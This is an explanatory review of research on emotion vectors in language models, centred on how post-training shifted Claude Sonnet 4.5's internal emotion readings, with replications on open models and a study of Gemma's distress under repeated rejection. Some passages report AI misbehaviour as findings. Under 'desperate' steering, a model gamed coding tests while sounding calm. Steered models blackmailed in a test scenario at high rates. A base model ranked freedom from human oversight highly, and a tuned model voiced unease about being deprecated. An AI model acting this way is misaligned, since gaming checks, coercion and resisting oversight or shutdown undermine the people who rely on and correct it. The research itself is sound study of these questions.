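Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of emotion before and after post-training. Replies alone cannot show whether post-training changes these representations or only the model's wording. In April 2026 they reported that post-training had increased the activation of representations of brooding, gloomy and reflective emotions and decreased it for playful, enthusiastic and spiteful ones. The change was similar on neutral and emotionally charged prompts. They do not claim that the model feels anything.

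### Making the vectors

Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 one-paragraph stories for each of the 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. The prompt banned the emotion's name and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through behaviour, dialogue and setting. In one story for "nervous", a man keeps wiping his palms on his jeans while he stares at a parcel meant for the previous tenant. The researchers read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the intended feeling came through.

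With $\mu_k$ as the average activation on the stories for emotion $k$, and $\bar\mu$ as the average across all the emotions, the procedure outlined in the first section is

$$e_k=\mu_k-\bar\mu,\qquad v_k=e_k-\sum_j (e_k\cdot q_j)\,q_j$$

Subtracting $\bar\mu$ removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The directions $q_j$ are those along which activations vary most in a separate set of deliberately unemotional dialogues about code, facts and household tasks. The team used enough of them to cover half the variation in those dialogues. An emotion vector's component along these directions probably has little to do with emotion, so the formula removes it. The uncleaned vectors gave the same overall results with more noise.

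Most of the measurements come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. A reading is the cosine similarity between an emotion vector and the activation at one token. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two are unrelated, and does not depend on the length of the activation.

Because Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories, the vectors reflect how it portrays each emotion. The stories rely heavily on sweaty palms, racing hearts and tight chests, and restrained or mixed feelings may be harder to capture this way.

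### Do the vectors track meaning or just emotional words?

A vector could still respond to cues such as sweaty palms in text without emotion words, so Sofroniew and colleagues also tested prompts in which the wording barely changes. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain, and only the number of milligrams varies, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The activation of the "afraid" vector rose with the dose.

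A second version is harder to explain by word-matching because the user is cheerful, saying that they feel great, their pain is gone, and they want help getting more Tylenol. When the dose changed from 1,000 to 8,000 mg, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers, with the largest difference at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Early layers showed no clear difference at the digit. Neither "1" nor "8" is frightening on its own, so the later layers must have combined the number with the rest of the sentence.

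The main comparison of the base and tuned models uses readings taken at the colon. To find out what these readings reflect, the team used eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as one from a user who is pleased with a reckless investment. Readings at the colon correlated at 0.87 with the average readings over the first 20 tokens of the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message. Readings at the colon therefore seem to reflect the emotional tone of the coming reply more than the user's mood, although eight prompts is a small test.

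Steering with the vectors also changed what the model wrote. At strength 0.5, it made the model more likely to complete "He feels" with the matching emotion word. With the "angry" vector, the model described clenched fists and bared teeth, but when asked how it felt, it said its systems were running properly. Across emotions, the sampled answers about itself showed the steered emotion less clearly than the "He feels" completions and expressed more doubt about whether it had feelings. Emotion and output seem partly disconnected when the assistant describes itself. Applying the same steering to the base model would show whether post-training caused this.

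Emotion can also affect a model's behaviour without showing in its tone. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a coding task whose tests it could pass only with a trick. Without steering, it used the trick in 30% of attempts. When steered slightly towards "desperate", it used the trick every time, yet the example transcript shows no desperation. A calm reply is therefore weak evidence that the model's internal representations are calm.

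### What changed after post-training

For the main comparison, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the base model and the finished model the same prompts in the same Human/Assistant format, which avoided the change of format that complicated the story experiment with base and tuned models. Some prompts were neutral questions. Others were psychologically challenging or emotionally charged, mostly in ways specific to an AI assistant. The researchers used the same 171 vectors in both models and always measured at the colon after "Assistant".

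These are the emotions they single out, with readings averaged over all the prompts:

| Emotion | Base model | Tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.0136 | 0.0267 | +0.0403 |
| Gloomy | 0.0023 | 0.0329 | +0.0307 |
| Reflective | −0.0038 | 0.0261 | +0.0299 |
| Vulnerable | 0.0094 | 0.0382 | +0.0288 |
| Sad | −0.0019 | 0.0246 | +0.0264 |
| Obstinate | 0.0187 | −0.0066 | −0.0253 |
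| Enthusiastic | 0.0058 | −0.0214 | −0.0272 |
| Exuberant | 0.0088 | −0.0189 | −0.0277 |
| Playful | −0.0024 | −0.0304 | −0.0279 |
| Spiteful | −0.0055 | −0.0359 | −0.0304 |

Readings of this kind are small. In the tests that varied a quantity such as a dose, they ranged from about −0.08 to 0.08, so the change for "brooding" is about a quarter of that range.

The differences between the two models grew from the early layers to the mid-late ones. The team expected this because later layers at the colon reflect the tone of the planned reply, which post-training is most likely to change.

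Sofroniew and colleagues report that post-training moved the assistant towards lower valence and arousal. They suggest that training pushed it away from both sycophantic enthusiasm and defensive hostility, and towards a more measured, contemplative manner.

### Less excitement, but more warmth as well as more gloom

Of the 171 readings, 88 rose, 82 fell and one did not change. The ten emotions above come from the two ends of that list, and the rest of it complicates the summary. Sofroniew and colleagues had already sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity. Averaging the published changes within each group gives this picture:

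| Group | Readings that rose | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Compassion and gratitude | 15 of 15 | +0.012 |
| Despair and shame | 22 of 32 | +0.012 |
| Depletion and disengagement | 11 of 15 | +0.008 |
| Peace and contentment | 7 of 9 | +0.007 |
| Fear and overwhelm | 28 of 41 | +0.006 |
| Suspicion | 0 of 3 | −0.008 |
| Hostile anger | 3 of 25 | −0.010 |
| Exuberant joy | 1 of 20 | −0.016 |
| Competitive pride | 1 of 9 | −0.018 |
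| Playful amusement | 0 of 2 | −0.026 |

Arousal fell overall, but some high-arousal emotions rose. Joy, play and hostility all dropped, while the anxiety terms "nervous", "tense" and "on edge" each rose by about 0.012. Within the fear group, mainly the milder forms rose. "Uneasy" gained 0.021, while "terrified" gained less than 0.002 and "hysterical" fell.

Valence became more negative overall rather than simply flattening to neutral, but the shift was much smaller than the examples of brooding and gloom imply. Emotions in the four clearly positive groups fell by an average of about 0.003, while those in the five clearly negative groups rose by about 0.004. Sadness and gloom became stronger, but compassion and gratitude rose as much on average as despair and shame, and "serene", "thankful" and "peaceful" each gained about 0.02.

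The tuned model's highest readings were for "empathetic", "sympathetic", "serene" and "compassionate", ahead of "vulnerable" and "gloomy". Comparing readings across emotions is risky because each vector can have its own baseline. When Hollowell tried a similar test on a base model, the raw readings matched the right emotion in none of 12 scenarios, and the expected pattern appeared only after subtracting each vector's average. Changes in a single emotion's reading are safer to interpret, and they also show warmth increasing.

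The readings for boredom and indifference both fell, so the model's flat tone doesn't seem to reflect either one. The pattern is closer to that of a serious, sympathetic listener. It also resembles the story experiment, in which tuning removed conflict and agitation but left sadness and warmth fairly steady.

The comparison is less informative about anger. "Furious" and "enraged" fell by only about 0.005, and "angry" hardly changed, though its vector activates during some refusals. In the hostile group, the large drops were in "impatient", "obstinate" and "stubborn". Both models had readings below zero for rage, probably because an assistant has little reason to be furious when asked about its own situation. A request to write about a massacre or an unjust sacking could produce a very different result.

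### A general shift, not a response to sensitive topics

Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training changed the model's emotion readings substantially on both neutral and challenging prompts, which suggests that it didn't just teach the model to dampen emotion on sensitive topics. Across the 171 emotions, the base and tuned readings correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on challenging ones. The changes in the readings (tuned minus base) correlated at 0.90 between the two kinds of prompt and were somewhat larger on the challenging ones.

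The simplest explanation is that post-training adds roughly the same vector $\delta$ to the activation on every prompt:

$$h_{\text{tuned}}(x)\approx h_{\text{base}}(x)+\delta$$

The projection onto any emotion vector $v_k$ would then change by $\delta\cdot v_k$ for every prompt $x$, and the correlation between the two sets of changes would be close to 1. A correlation of 0.90 means most of the pattern is shared. The changes are larger on challenging prompts, so there may be an additional effect on charged subjects, but it appears to be smaller than the shared effect.

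The 0.90 is weaker evidence than it would be if the 171 measurements were independent. Vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions, and two dimensions account for about 41% of the variation among them. If $\delta$ lay along either of those dimensions, dozens of readings would move together. $\delta$ could also include a change that has little to do with emotion but overlaps with some of the vectors, such as a stronger tendency to give organised answers. Measuring how far readings along unrelated directions moved during the same training would be a useful control.

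These averages can reveal a shift but not compression. A separate part of the study allows a rough check. The team asked both models how they would feel about each of 64 activities, from writing poetry to helping with a cyberattack, and took readings on the words describing the activity. Across 59 of these activities, the reading for "blissful" fell every time, by 0.006 on average. Fitting a line gives

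$$\text{tuned}\approx 0.90\times\text{base}-0.005$$

The slope is a little below 1, so there is some compression, but the main change is a constant drop. This is only one emotion, measured while the model reads a prompt rather than immediately before it replies, so it doesn't show how the reply itself is compressed. A similar prompt-by-prompt table for the colon readings would be much more useful.

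The same experiment shows a change specific to unsafe and misaligned behaviour. The team ranked all 64 activities by having the models choose between pairs of them. "Be free from human oversight and monitoring" was in the upper half of the base model's ranking but in the bottom ten of the tuned model's. The activity's "blissful" reading fell by 0.006, the same as the average for all the activities, and its "hostile" reading hardly moved. Post-training seems to have taught the model to avoid this option without changing its emotional associations by an unusual amount, which is some evidence that a model can learn a safety preference separately from a general change in emotional tone.

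Safety training may still have caused the general shift, because rewarding caution on dangerous requests can make a model's character more cautious everywhere. The high correlation is evidence against a mechanism that activates only on sensitive topics, but it doesn't show which examples or rewards produced $\delta$.

### Flattery and deprecation

In one published example, a user tells the model that it is basically perfect and the wisest AI they have ever met, then asks how it receives this. Post-training lowered the readings for "jubilant", "exuberant" and "ecstatic" and raised them for "brooding", "sullen" and "gloomy". The base model replied that it was flattered but had limitations and was always learning. The post-trained model disputed the praise and said that it "makes me a bit uncomfortable".

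In the other example, the user asks how the model feels about the possibility that Anthropic will deprecate it (withdraw it from service). "Docile" was high in both models. After post-training, "brooding" became strong, while "cheerful" and "self-confident" fell sharply. The base model wrote that it would accept the decision and had no personal desires or fears about its existence. The post-trained model wrote that, if it has anything like continuous experience, "there's something unsettling about obsolescence".

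Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the tuned model's first reply as blunter and its second as slightly more negative. Both are also arguably less flat than the base model's polite, generic answers, because they express a definite discomfort. The text seems to have become more intense even though valence and arousal fell inside the model. Two hand-picked examples cannot show how common this is, but they are a reason not to treat a fall in arousal readings as a measure of flat writing.

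In its replies, the base model described itself as an AI assistant that Anthropic had created to be helpful, harmless and honest. Presumably it had seen text about or by earlier assistants during pretraining, and the Human/Assistant format prompted it to imitate them. If so, the before-and-after comparison is between two assistant personas. The base model may have a much wider emotional range when it writes as a novelist or an angry columnist, which these prompts would not reveal.

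### Emotion that the context implies but the reply withholds

The comparison used only the vectors made from stories, in which characters openly show what they feel. Sofroniew and colleagues also built "emotion deflection vectors" from dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion but shows another, such as a man who is desperate about a lost promotion but discusses it calmly with a colleague. When they steered the model towards one of these vectors, characters tended to deny the emotion. For example, a man whose marriage was collapsing insisted, "I'm not desperate."

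These deflection vectors point in very different directions from the story vectors for the same emotions, so a story vector for anger could miss anger that the model represents as unexpressed. This happened in the tuned model when users complained about the assistant. It usually answered calmly, and on its turn the deflection vector for anger was active while the story vector was not. When users described an injustice, such as a neighbour beating his children, the model did not suppress its negative reaction and the deflection vector stayed inactive. The tuned Sonnet 4.5 therefore seems to mute anger when it would be directed at the user, but not on every charged subject.

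The deflection vectors are less well understood than the story vectors, and they also activated on some strongly positive prompts, which the team could not explain. Measuring them in the base model would directly test whether post-training teaches the assistant to withhold emotion.

### The assumption that the vectors keep their meaning

All the before-and-after results depend on the vectors representing the same emotions in both models. Sofroniew and colleagues took the vectors from the tuned model and applied them to the base model, and they say they did not measure whether the directions had changed. If the base model represents gloom along a slightly different direction, its reading will be wrong, and part of the apparent rise could be measurement error.

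The assumption has some indirect support. In both models, the team checked whether the emotions whose readings best predicted the model's preferences were also the ones that changed those preferences most under steering. The correlation was 0.87 in the base model and 0.85 in the tuned one, which suggests that the vectors play related roles in both. It is also evidence that emotion isn't generally disconnected from output, though the output here was a choice between two activities, and the model's tone might respond differently.

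The study also covers only one model, and outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because Anthropic has not released the weights. The model's base and tuned versions differ by all of post-training. Unease about praise, for example, could come from training against sycophancy or from work on the model's character, and there is no intermediate checkpoint to separate those effects from the effects of harm prevention.

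### Replications on open models

Researchers have rebuilt the vectors in several open models. Hong's *Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (2026) followed the original method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a full set of 205,200 stories. *Gemotions*, an informal project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, used a compressed version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* covers the open Swiss model Apertus-8B and E4B, a small Gemma 4. The table compares these results with Hollowell's earlier one. The correlations are between the two main dimensions of the emotion vectors and human ratings.

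| Study | Model | Stories per emotion | Valence | Arousal | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,200 | 0.81 | 0.66 | Base and tuned |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B | 1,200 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Base |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Apertus-8B | 9 | up to 0.76 | up to 0.45 | Tuned |
| *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* | Gemma 4 E4B | 9 | up to 0.83 | up to 0.41 | Tuned |
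| *Gemotions* | Gemma 4 31B | 1,000 | not given | not given | Tuned |
| Hong | Llama 3.1 8B | 1,200 | not given | not given | Tuned |

Valence is the main dimension wherever anyone has looked for it, but arousal is much less consistent. In the larger Gemma 4, the second dimension separated stubborn and vengeful emotions from serene and nostalgic ones, which *Gemotions* does not count as a clean match for arousal. In the two smaller models, arousal's correlation with human ratings was at most 0.21 when Apertus had written the stories.

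Recovering this geometry is a fairly weak test. Hollowell found a valence correlation of 0.48 in Gemma 2's static word embeddings, before any layer had processed the text, and Sofroniew and colleagues also expected simple embeddings to show similar structure. The drug-dose test is more demanding, and it replicates. Hong ran six prompts of this kind with four emotions each, and 19 of the 24 readings moved in the expected direction. The vectors also correctly identified the intended emotion in 9 of 12 situations that did not name it. Hong had first screened several open models and chosen the best, so a typical one might do worse.

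Steering has replicated less well. In Sonnet 4.5, steering towards "blissful" made the model prefer the steered activities, and steering towards "hostile" had the opposite effect. In Llama, Hong found the reverse pattern across emotions, with far smaller changes. Hong attributes this to positive steering making Llama reject unsafe activities so strongly that the average fell. Steering a single layer, rather than several as in the original study, may also have weakened the effect. *Gemotions* tested steering in a scenario where the model can blackmail someone. Blackmail rates ranged from 82% with calm added to 91% with calm removed, compared with 86% without steering. With 100 trials per condition, differences of five points or less from the unsteered rate could easily be chance.

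None of these four replications compares the same model before and after post-training, which is the comparison that matters most for flat tone. Three tested only tuned models, and Hollowell tested only a base model. Hollowell proposes running the same procedure on the tuned version of Gemma 2 27B. This would keep the developer and pretraining fixed and measure how far the emotion directions themselves move.

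## Small open models: whether tuning rearranges emotion representations

The Claude comparison used one set of emotion vectors for both versions of the model, on the assumption that post-training had not moved them. Researchers can check that assumption in open models by computing the vectors separately in the base and tuned versions. In most of the models tested so far, the emotions keep almost the same arrangement relative to one another after tuning. This is good evidence against erasure, but only weak evidence for or against the other explanations of flat tone.

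### Comparing emotions by their distances

Activations from models of different widths have no common axes, so researchers often compare the relations between emotions instead. A representational dissimilarity matrix is a table of how far apart every pair of concepts is inside one model. A common distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. Here is an invented example with three emotions:

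| Pair | Base model | Tuned model A | Tuned model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sad and gloomy | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Gloomy and happy | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Sad and happy | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares only the order of the distances. Model A keeps the base model's order, so the correlation is 1, even though happy has moved closer to the other two emotions. In model B, gloomy has moved next to happy, and the correlation drops to 0.5.

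Some changes leave no trace in such a table. Suppose tuning multiplies every emotion vector $v_i$ by the same positive number $c$ and turns them all together by a rotation $R$. Then

$$\cos(cRv_i,\;cRv_j)=\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

and no distance changes. Tuning could halve the length of every emotion vector, which would be compression, and the table would look the same. It could also turn all the vectors together, so that vectors from the tuned model would give wrong readings in the base model. A constant shift disappears too, because researchers subtract the average activation before they compute the distances.

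### Six model families

Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, built these tables for the base and tuned versions of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Jeong gave every model the same short third-person passages, which conveyed 21 emotions (counting "neutral" as one). For each emotion, Jeong averaged the last-token activations over its passages and subtracted the average over all 21 emotions. The activations came from the layer that separated the emotions best in each model.

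| Model | Correlation between base and tuned tables |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.985 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.975 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.950 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.922 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.918 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.190 |

For comparison, the tuned versions of the first five models correlated with one another at 0.74 to 0.92. Tuning therefore usually changed the arrangement less than switching models did. Llama 3.2 3B is a partial exception, because its tuned version correlated as strongly with the tuned Llama 3.1 8B (0.919) as with its own base version.

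Jeong suggests that the emotion representations in the base Gemma-3 1B were not yet organised, and that tuning restructures only immature representations like these. The evidence for this is thin. The base model's activations on unrelated sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", had an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Because the activations pointed in nearly the same direction, small numerical errors could dominate the table. The base model's table also correlated at only 0.17 to 0.25 with every other model's, which looks more like noise than a different arrangement of emotions.

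Numerical precision may also explain part of the change. Jeong ran the models in 16-bit arithmetic, and the base Gemma produced invalid values from about layer 12 onward. The best layer moved from 9 to 15 after tuning, but the base model had no valid values at layer 15 to compare. The spread of values in the table also halved, from 0.333 to 0.165. Jeong defines a wide spread as a sign that a model tells emotions apart well, but treats the base Gemma's wide spread as a sign of immaturity. Jeong acknowledges that a single model can't settle the question and suggests repeating the measurement at higher precision.

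### Gemma 2 at three sizes

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a larger test, covering all 171 emotions in base and tuned Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Hollowell registered the main predictions in advance. The base and tuned models read the same stories as raw text, so prompt format can't explain any difference between them.

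Hollowell also measured the noise. Recomputing one model's vectors from resampled stories gave tables that agreed at 0.9976 or higher in 95% of cases, where 1 means identical. Agreement between different models ranged from 0.9917 to 0.9964 across nine comparisons, three between base and tuned versions and six between sizes. Tuning therefore had a detectable effect on the arrangement, but a very small one. (Hollowell's measure isn't a rank correlation, so these figures aren't directly comparable with Jeong's.)

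The words in the stories could produce much of this agreement. Hollowell fitted a rigid map from one model's emotion vectors to another's. For almost every emotion left out of the fitting, the mapped vector landed nearest to the same emotion in the other model. But the same test worked on vectors built from static word embeddings. When the two sets of vectors came from stories on different topics, word counts matched the emotions about as well, getting roughly 88% correct.

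The two main axes changed slightly. The table shows their correlations with human ratings:

| Gemma 2 size | Valence, base | Valence, tuned | Arousal, base | Arousal, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.711 | 0.764 | 0.499 | 0.363 |
| 9B | 0.715 | 0.777 | 0.577 | 0.554 |
| 27B | 0.720 | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.578 |

Hollowell predicted that tuning would raise both correlations, but the arousal correlation fell at every model size. Every change was smaller than 0.15, the minimum Hollowell had set in advance, and the average changes were not significant in the registered test. A later analysis, which accounted for both versions being tested on the same 45 rated emotions, suggested that the small changes were consistent.

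The fall in the arousal correlation fits the loss of agitated emotion in the story experiment, but the correlation is sensitive to the choice of layer. In the 2B base model, taking the vectors from the next layer raised it from 0.499 to 0.656, a larger change than tuning produced at any model size. The correlation also measures how well an axis orders the emotions, not how strongly the model represents or expresses arousal.

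Hollowell aligned the two main axes of the base and tuned versions and found that "regretful" and "guilty" were among the six emotions that had moved furthest at all three sizes. Hollowell then tested whether tuning moves self-conscious moral emotions in general and found no detectable effect, but the test included only seven such emotions.

Tuning can also change a model's emotion readings without rearranging its emotion representations. Hollowell applied the tuned model's vectors to both versions as they read 500 neutral dialogues. At 27B, tuning raised "resigned", "docile", "indifferent" and several kinds of anxiety, and lowered "nostalgic", "reflective", "sympathetic" and several kinds of guilt. In Claude, by contrast, "reflective" rose and "indifferent" fell. The Gemma changes also varied across model sizes. The 27B pattern correlated at only 0.23 with the 2B pattern and 0.17 with the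 9B pattern. Claude's more brooding profile may therefore come from its particular post-training, or it could be specific to the moment just before a reply, when the Anthropic team took its readings.

### How distinct the emotions are

A rank correlation ignores how far apart the emotions are overall, as model A in the invented example shows. Jeong measured this in a companion paper, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), using the average cosine similarity over all pairs of 20 emotion vectors. Lower is better, and a value near 1 means that all the vectors point almost the same way.

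Jeong computed the vectors in two ways. For the writing method, the model wrote ten stories per emotion, and Jeong took the activations halfway through each one. For the reading method, the model read three prepared passages per emotion.

| Model | Writing, base | Writing, tuned | Reading, base | Reading, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.633 | 0.441 | 0.668 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.630 | 0.606 |
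| Mistral 7B | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.597 | 0.601 |

With the writing method, tuning made emotions much more distinct in Llama 3.2, slightly more distinct in Llama 3.1 and no more distinct in Mistral. If tuning had erased emotions, the vectors should have become harder to tell apart, and that didn't happen in any of the three.

The improvement in Llama may come partly from better stories. A base model often fails to follow a request to write about a particular emotion, and vague or wandering stories would produce similar vectors for different emotions. The reading method avoids this problem and shows a smaller improvement in both Llama models.

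The difference between families may also come from numerical precision. Jeong explains in the paper on shared geometry that the companion study ran Llama 3.1 and Mistral in 8-bit arithmetic to save memory, and the smaller models in 16-bit. So the one model with a strong effect was also the only one of these three run at the higher precision. Jeong found that precision can change a model's emotion table a great deal. Tables from the same tuned model at 8 and 16 bits correlated at only 0.22 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama 3.1.

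The choice of baseline affects the measure too. In the writing method, Jeong subtracted the average activation on neutral stories. Each emotion vector then contains a part $c$ that all emotional writing shares and a part $u_k$ that is specific to one emotion. If the specific parts are equally long and unrelated to $c$ and to one another, the cosine similarity between any two emotion vectors is

$$\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

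where $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of each specific part. If $c$ is as long as the specific parts, the result is 0.5, even though the emotions themselves are completely distinct. The drop from 0.633 to 0.441 in Llama 3.2 could mean that tuning strengthened the differences between emotions, or that it weakened what they have in common.

### Directions that turned away from safety

All these comparisons are among emotions, so they would miss a change in how emotions relate to something else, such as refusal. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) measured such a change in Llama-3-8B, but for claims about minds rather than emotions, in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*. Their safety direction was the average activation on refusals of 260 harmful requests minus the average on compliant answers to the same requests. They computed this and three other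 directions separately in the base and tuned models, then measured the angles between the directions and averaged them over layers.

| Direction | What it contrasts | Angle to safety, base | Angle to safety, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributing minds | Affirming or denying that chatbots, machines, animals or natural objects have minds | 100° | 110° |
| Consciousness | Affirming or denying that the model itself is conscious | 94° | 100° |
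| Theory of mind | Right or wrong answers about what a character thinks or wants | 86° | 86° |

Two directions are unrelated at 90° and point partly opposite ways at larger angles. So after tuning, activations that affirm a mind lie further towards the compliant end of the safety direction. As a control, Kim and colleagues asked about physical properties of the same subjects, such as a robot's durability, and found no significant change. The change therefore seems to concern minds, not just robots or animals as topics.

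The cosine of the angle gives the size of the link. If an activation moves one unit along the safety direction, its component along the mind-attribution direction changes by −0.17 at 100° and by −0.34 at 110°. The link has roughly doubled, but the two directions still overlap little, since only about 12% of the squared length of one lies along the other at 110°.

A change of angle affects the output only if the model's activations move along the safety direction on the prompts in question and later layers use the mind-attribution direction to choose words. Output can also change while every angle stays the same, for example if later layers stop responding to a direction. Kim and colleagues steered only tuned models, so their interventions don't show whether the rotation affected the replies.

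The measurement has other limits. The team recomputed the safety direction in each model, so either direction in a pair could have moved. The significance tests treat the 32 layers as separate observations, but neighbouring layers carry much the same information, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. The paper attributes the rotation to safety training, but the comparison covers all of Llama's post-training.

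### Reinforcement learning and an existing good-or-bad axis

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) controlled the training themselves, so they could isolate its effect. They used reinforcement learning to teach several language models to move through a maze described in text. Emoji with no emotional associations marked the squares. One emoji brought a reward, another a penalty, and a third a very small deduction for each step. They then computed one direction for routes that ended in the reward and another for routes that ended in the penalty.

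The two directions pointed almost opposite ways, so they form a single good-or-bad axis. Steering towards the penalty end made the models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more, express more uncertainty and keep backtracking. Steering towards the reward end did the reverse. The same steering worked on models that had never been trained on the maze. Han and colleagues conclude that the training attached the maze's outcomes to an axis that was already there. Hollowell notes that they found the axis in Qwen3-4B-Base, before any instruction tuning.

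This axis is related to the valence axis of the emotion vectors, but only weakly. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026), who doubts that the evidence establishes functional valence, reports a cosine similarity of 0.12 between the two. Random directions in a space of 2,500 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real, but it accounts for only about 1.4% of either direction's squared length. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found another direction of this general kind in Qwen3-8B. It tracks whether the model's current approach is working and affects the model's confidence.

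Post-training might therefore change tone by changing which situations activate an existing direction, without moving the direction itself. If training penalised heated replies, heated subjects might come to activate the penalty end of the axis, and the model would answer them with more doubt. This is speculative, because the maze had no emotional content. The effect largely persisted when Han and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning.

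### How strong the case against erasure is

A good way to test whether tuning erases emotion representations is to train new probes in each model and use texts without emotional words. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) did this with 96 short scenes, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched and an urn nearby. In base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, probes separated these scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. Identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed was harder, but scores were only 1% to 7% lower than on texts with emotional words.

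Near-perfect scores can still hide a partial loss. Hollowell's comparison could also miss one because it used averages over 1,200 stories per emotion. Tuning could leave an emotion's average position unchanged but scatter individual texts more widely around it, making them harder to tell apart.

Erasure is unlikely to explain flat tone in these models. But the largest has only 27 billion parameters, and much of the best evidence comes from the Llama and Gemma families. Most measurements were taken while the models read supplied text, and the studies didn't check whether the same models' replies had become flatter, so disconnection remains possible.

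The results only partly support the Claude comparison's assumption, because the distances in the table would stay the same if tuning rotated all the emotion vectors together. Researchers could check for this by computing each emotion's vector in both versions of a model and measuring the angle between the two. Comparing the vectors' lengths would also show whether tuning had compressed them.

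## Gemma, Qwen and OLMo: post-training that raises or lowers distress

In March 2026, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders reported in *Gemma Needs Help* that post-training made Google's Gemma 3 27B express more distress, but made models from two other open families, Qwen and OLMo, express less. They then removed most of Gemma's distress with a small amount of extra training and looked inside the model to see what had changed. They studied distress at the model's own failures, a narrower subject than tone on charged topics. But the extra training is a rare case in which researchers deliberately reduced a model's emotional output while changing little else.

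### Repeated rejection

In the test, Soligo and colleagues give a model a task and then reject its answers, right or wrong. Often the task is an impossible number puzzle, such as reaching 156 from 4, 6, 25 and 100 without ever producing 150, and they falsely tell the model that a solution exists. Other conversations start with a simple question, such as the capital of France, or a real request from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Most rejections are neutral ("No, that's not right. Try again."), but some are aggressive, disappointed or sarcastic. The conversations last three to eight turns, and the researchers collected 4,000 replies from each of nine models.

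Claude Sonnet 4 picked out the most negative quote in each reply and rated it from 0 (no negative emotion) to 10 (a complete breakdown). A mild apology scores 1 or 2, and the researchers count 5 or more as high frustration.

As a check on the judge, GPT-5-mini rescored 260 replies using the same instructions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.79, and for 78% of the replies they were within one point of each other. This suggests the two models apply the scale similarly, but it doesn't show whether people would agree with them. Some of the top scores for calm models look like mistakes. For example, OLMo's highest-scoring reply to a WildChat request, rated 5, is about text settings on Android and contains the stray phrase "unbearable text mode".

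Errors like that are far too rare to explain the results. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of Gemma 27B's replies scored 5 or more, compared with less than 1% for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. One reply that scored 6 included "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and the worst replies turned into capital letters and crying emojis.

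When the user said "Okay" or "Continue" instead of rejecting the answer, Gemma's average distress score on the puzzles stayed at about 1.7, so being stuck on a puzzle did not cause the distress by itself. Gemma's own earlier replies made the distress worse. When the researchers hid those replies from the model, about 14% of its fifth replies scored 5 or more, compared with about 80% in the normal conversation.

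Editing Gemma's earlier replies to sound calm only delays the distress. In *gemma gets help mitigating frustration and self deletion*, Shah made this edit and then resumed the rejections, and high frustration returned within five to seven turns. Shah concludes that the model regenerates its frustration from the situation rather than simply copying it from the conversation.

### How tuning separated three similar base models

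Base models can't take this test directly because they don't reliably answer chat messages, so Soligo and colleagues had base and tuned models continue the same partly written replies. They started with 20 replies in which tuned Gemma had scored 5 or more, half to puzzles and half to text questions. They cut each reply where the first emotional phrase appeared. They also cut the puzzle replies after 20 tokens to see whether a model would introduce distress from a neutral start.

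Claude Sonnet then paraphrased the openings, keeping their meaning and emotional level, because Gemma's phrasing might otherwise have influenced the results. Each model wrote 50 continuations of each opening, and the judge scored only the new text. The researchers used Qwen 2.5 because the base version of Qwen 3 32B was not public.

The three base models behaved similarly, especially on puzzles, where none averaged more than 1.5. On text questions, base OLMo expressed the most distress, with 14% of continuations scoring 5 or more, compared with 8% for Gemma and 5% for Qwen. Tuning raised frustration in Gemma and lowered it in the other two. From the neutral puzzle openings, tuned Gemma produced high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its base version, while tuned Qwen and tuned OLMo produced none.

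These percentages rest on few examples. With ten openings and 50 continuations of each, 6% and 2% are about 30 and 10 replies, and most of them could have come from one or two openings. The openings also came from replies in which tuned Gemma had become distressed, so it was likely to become distressed again. The paraphrasing covered only the final reply, so the earlier turns kept Gemma's own wording. These limitations could exaggerate the rise in Gemma, but they would not explain why tuning lowered frustration in Qwen and OLMo.

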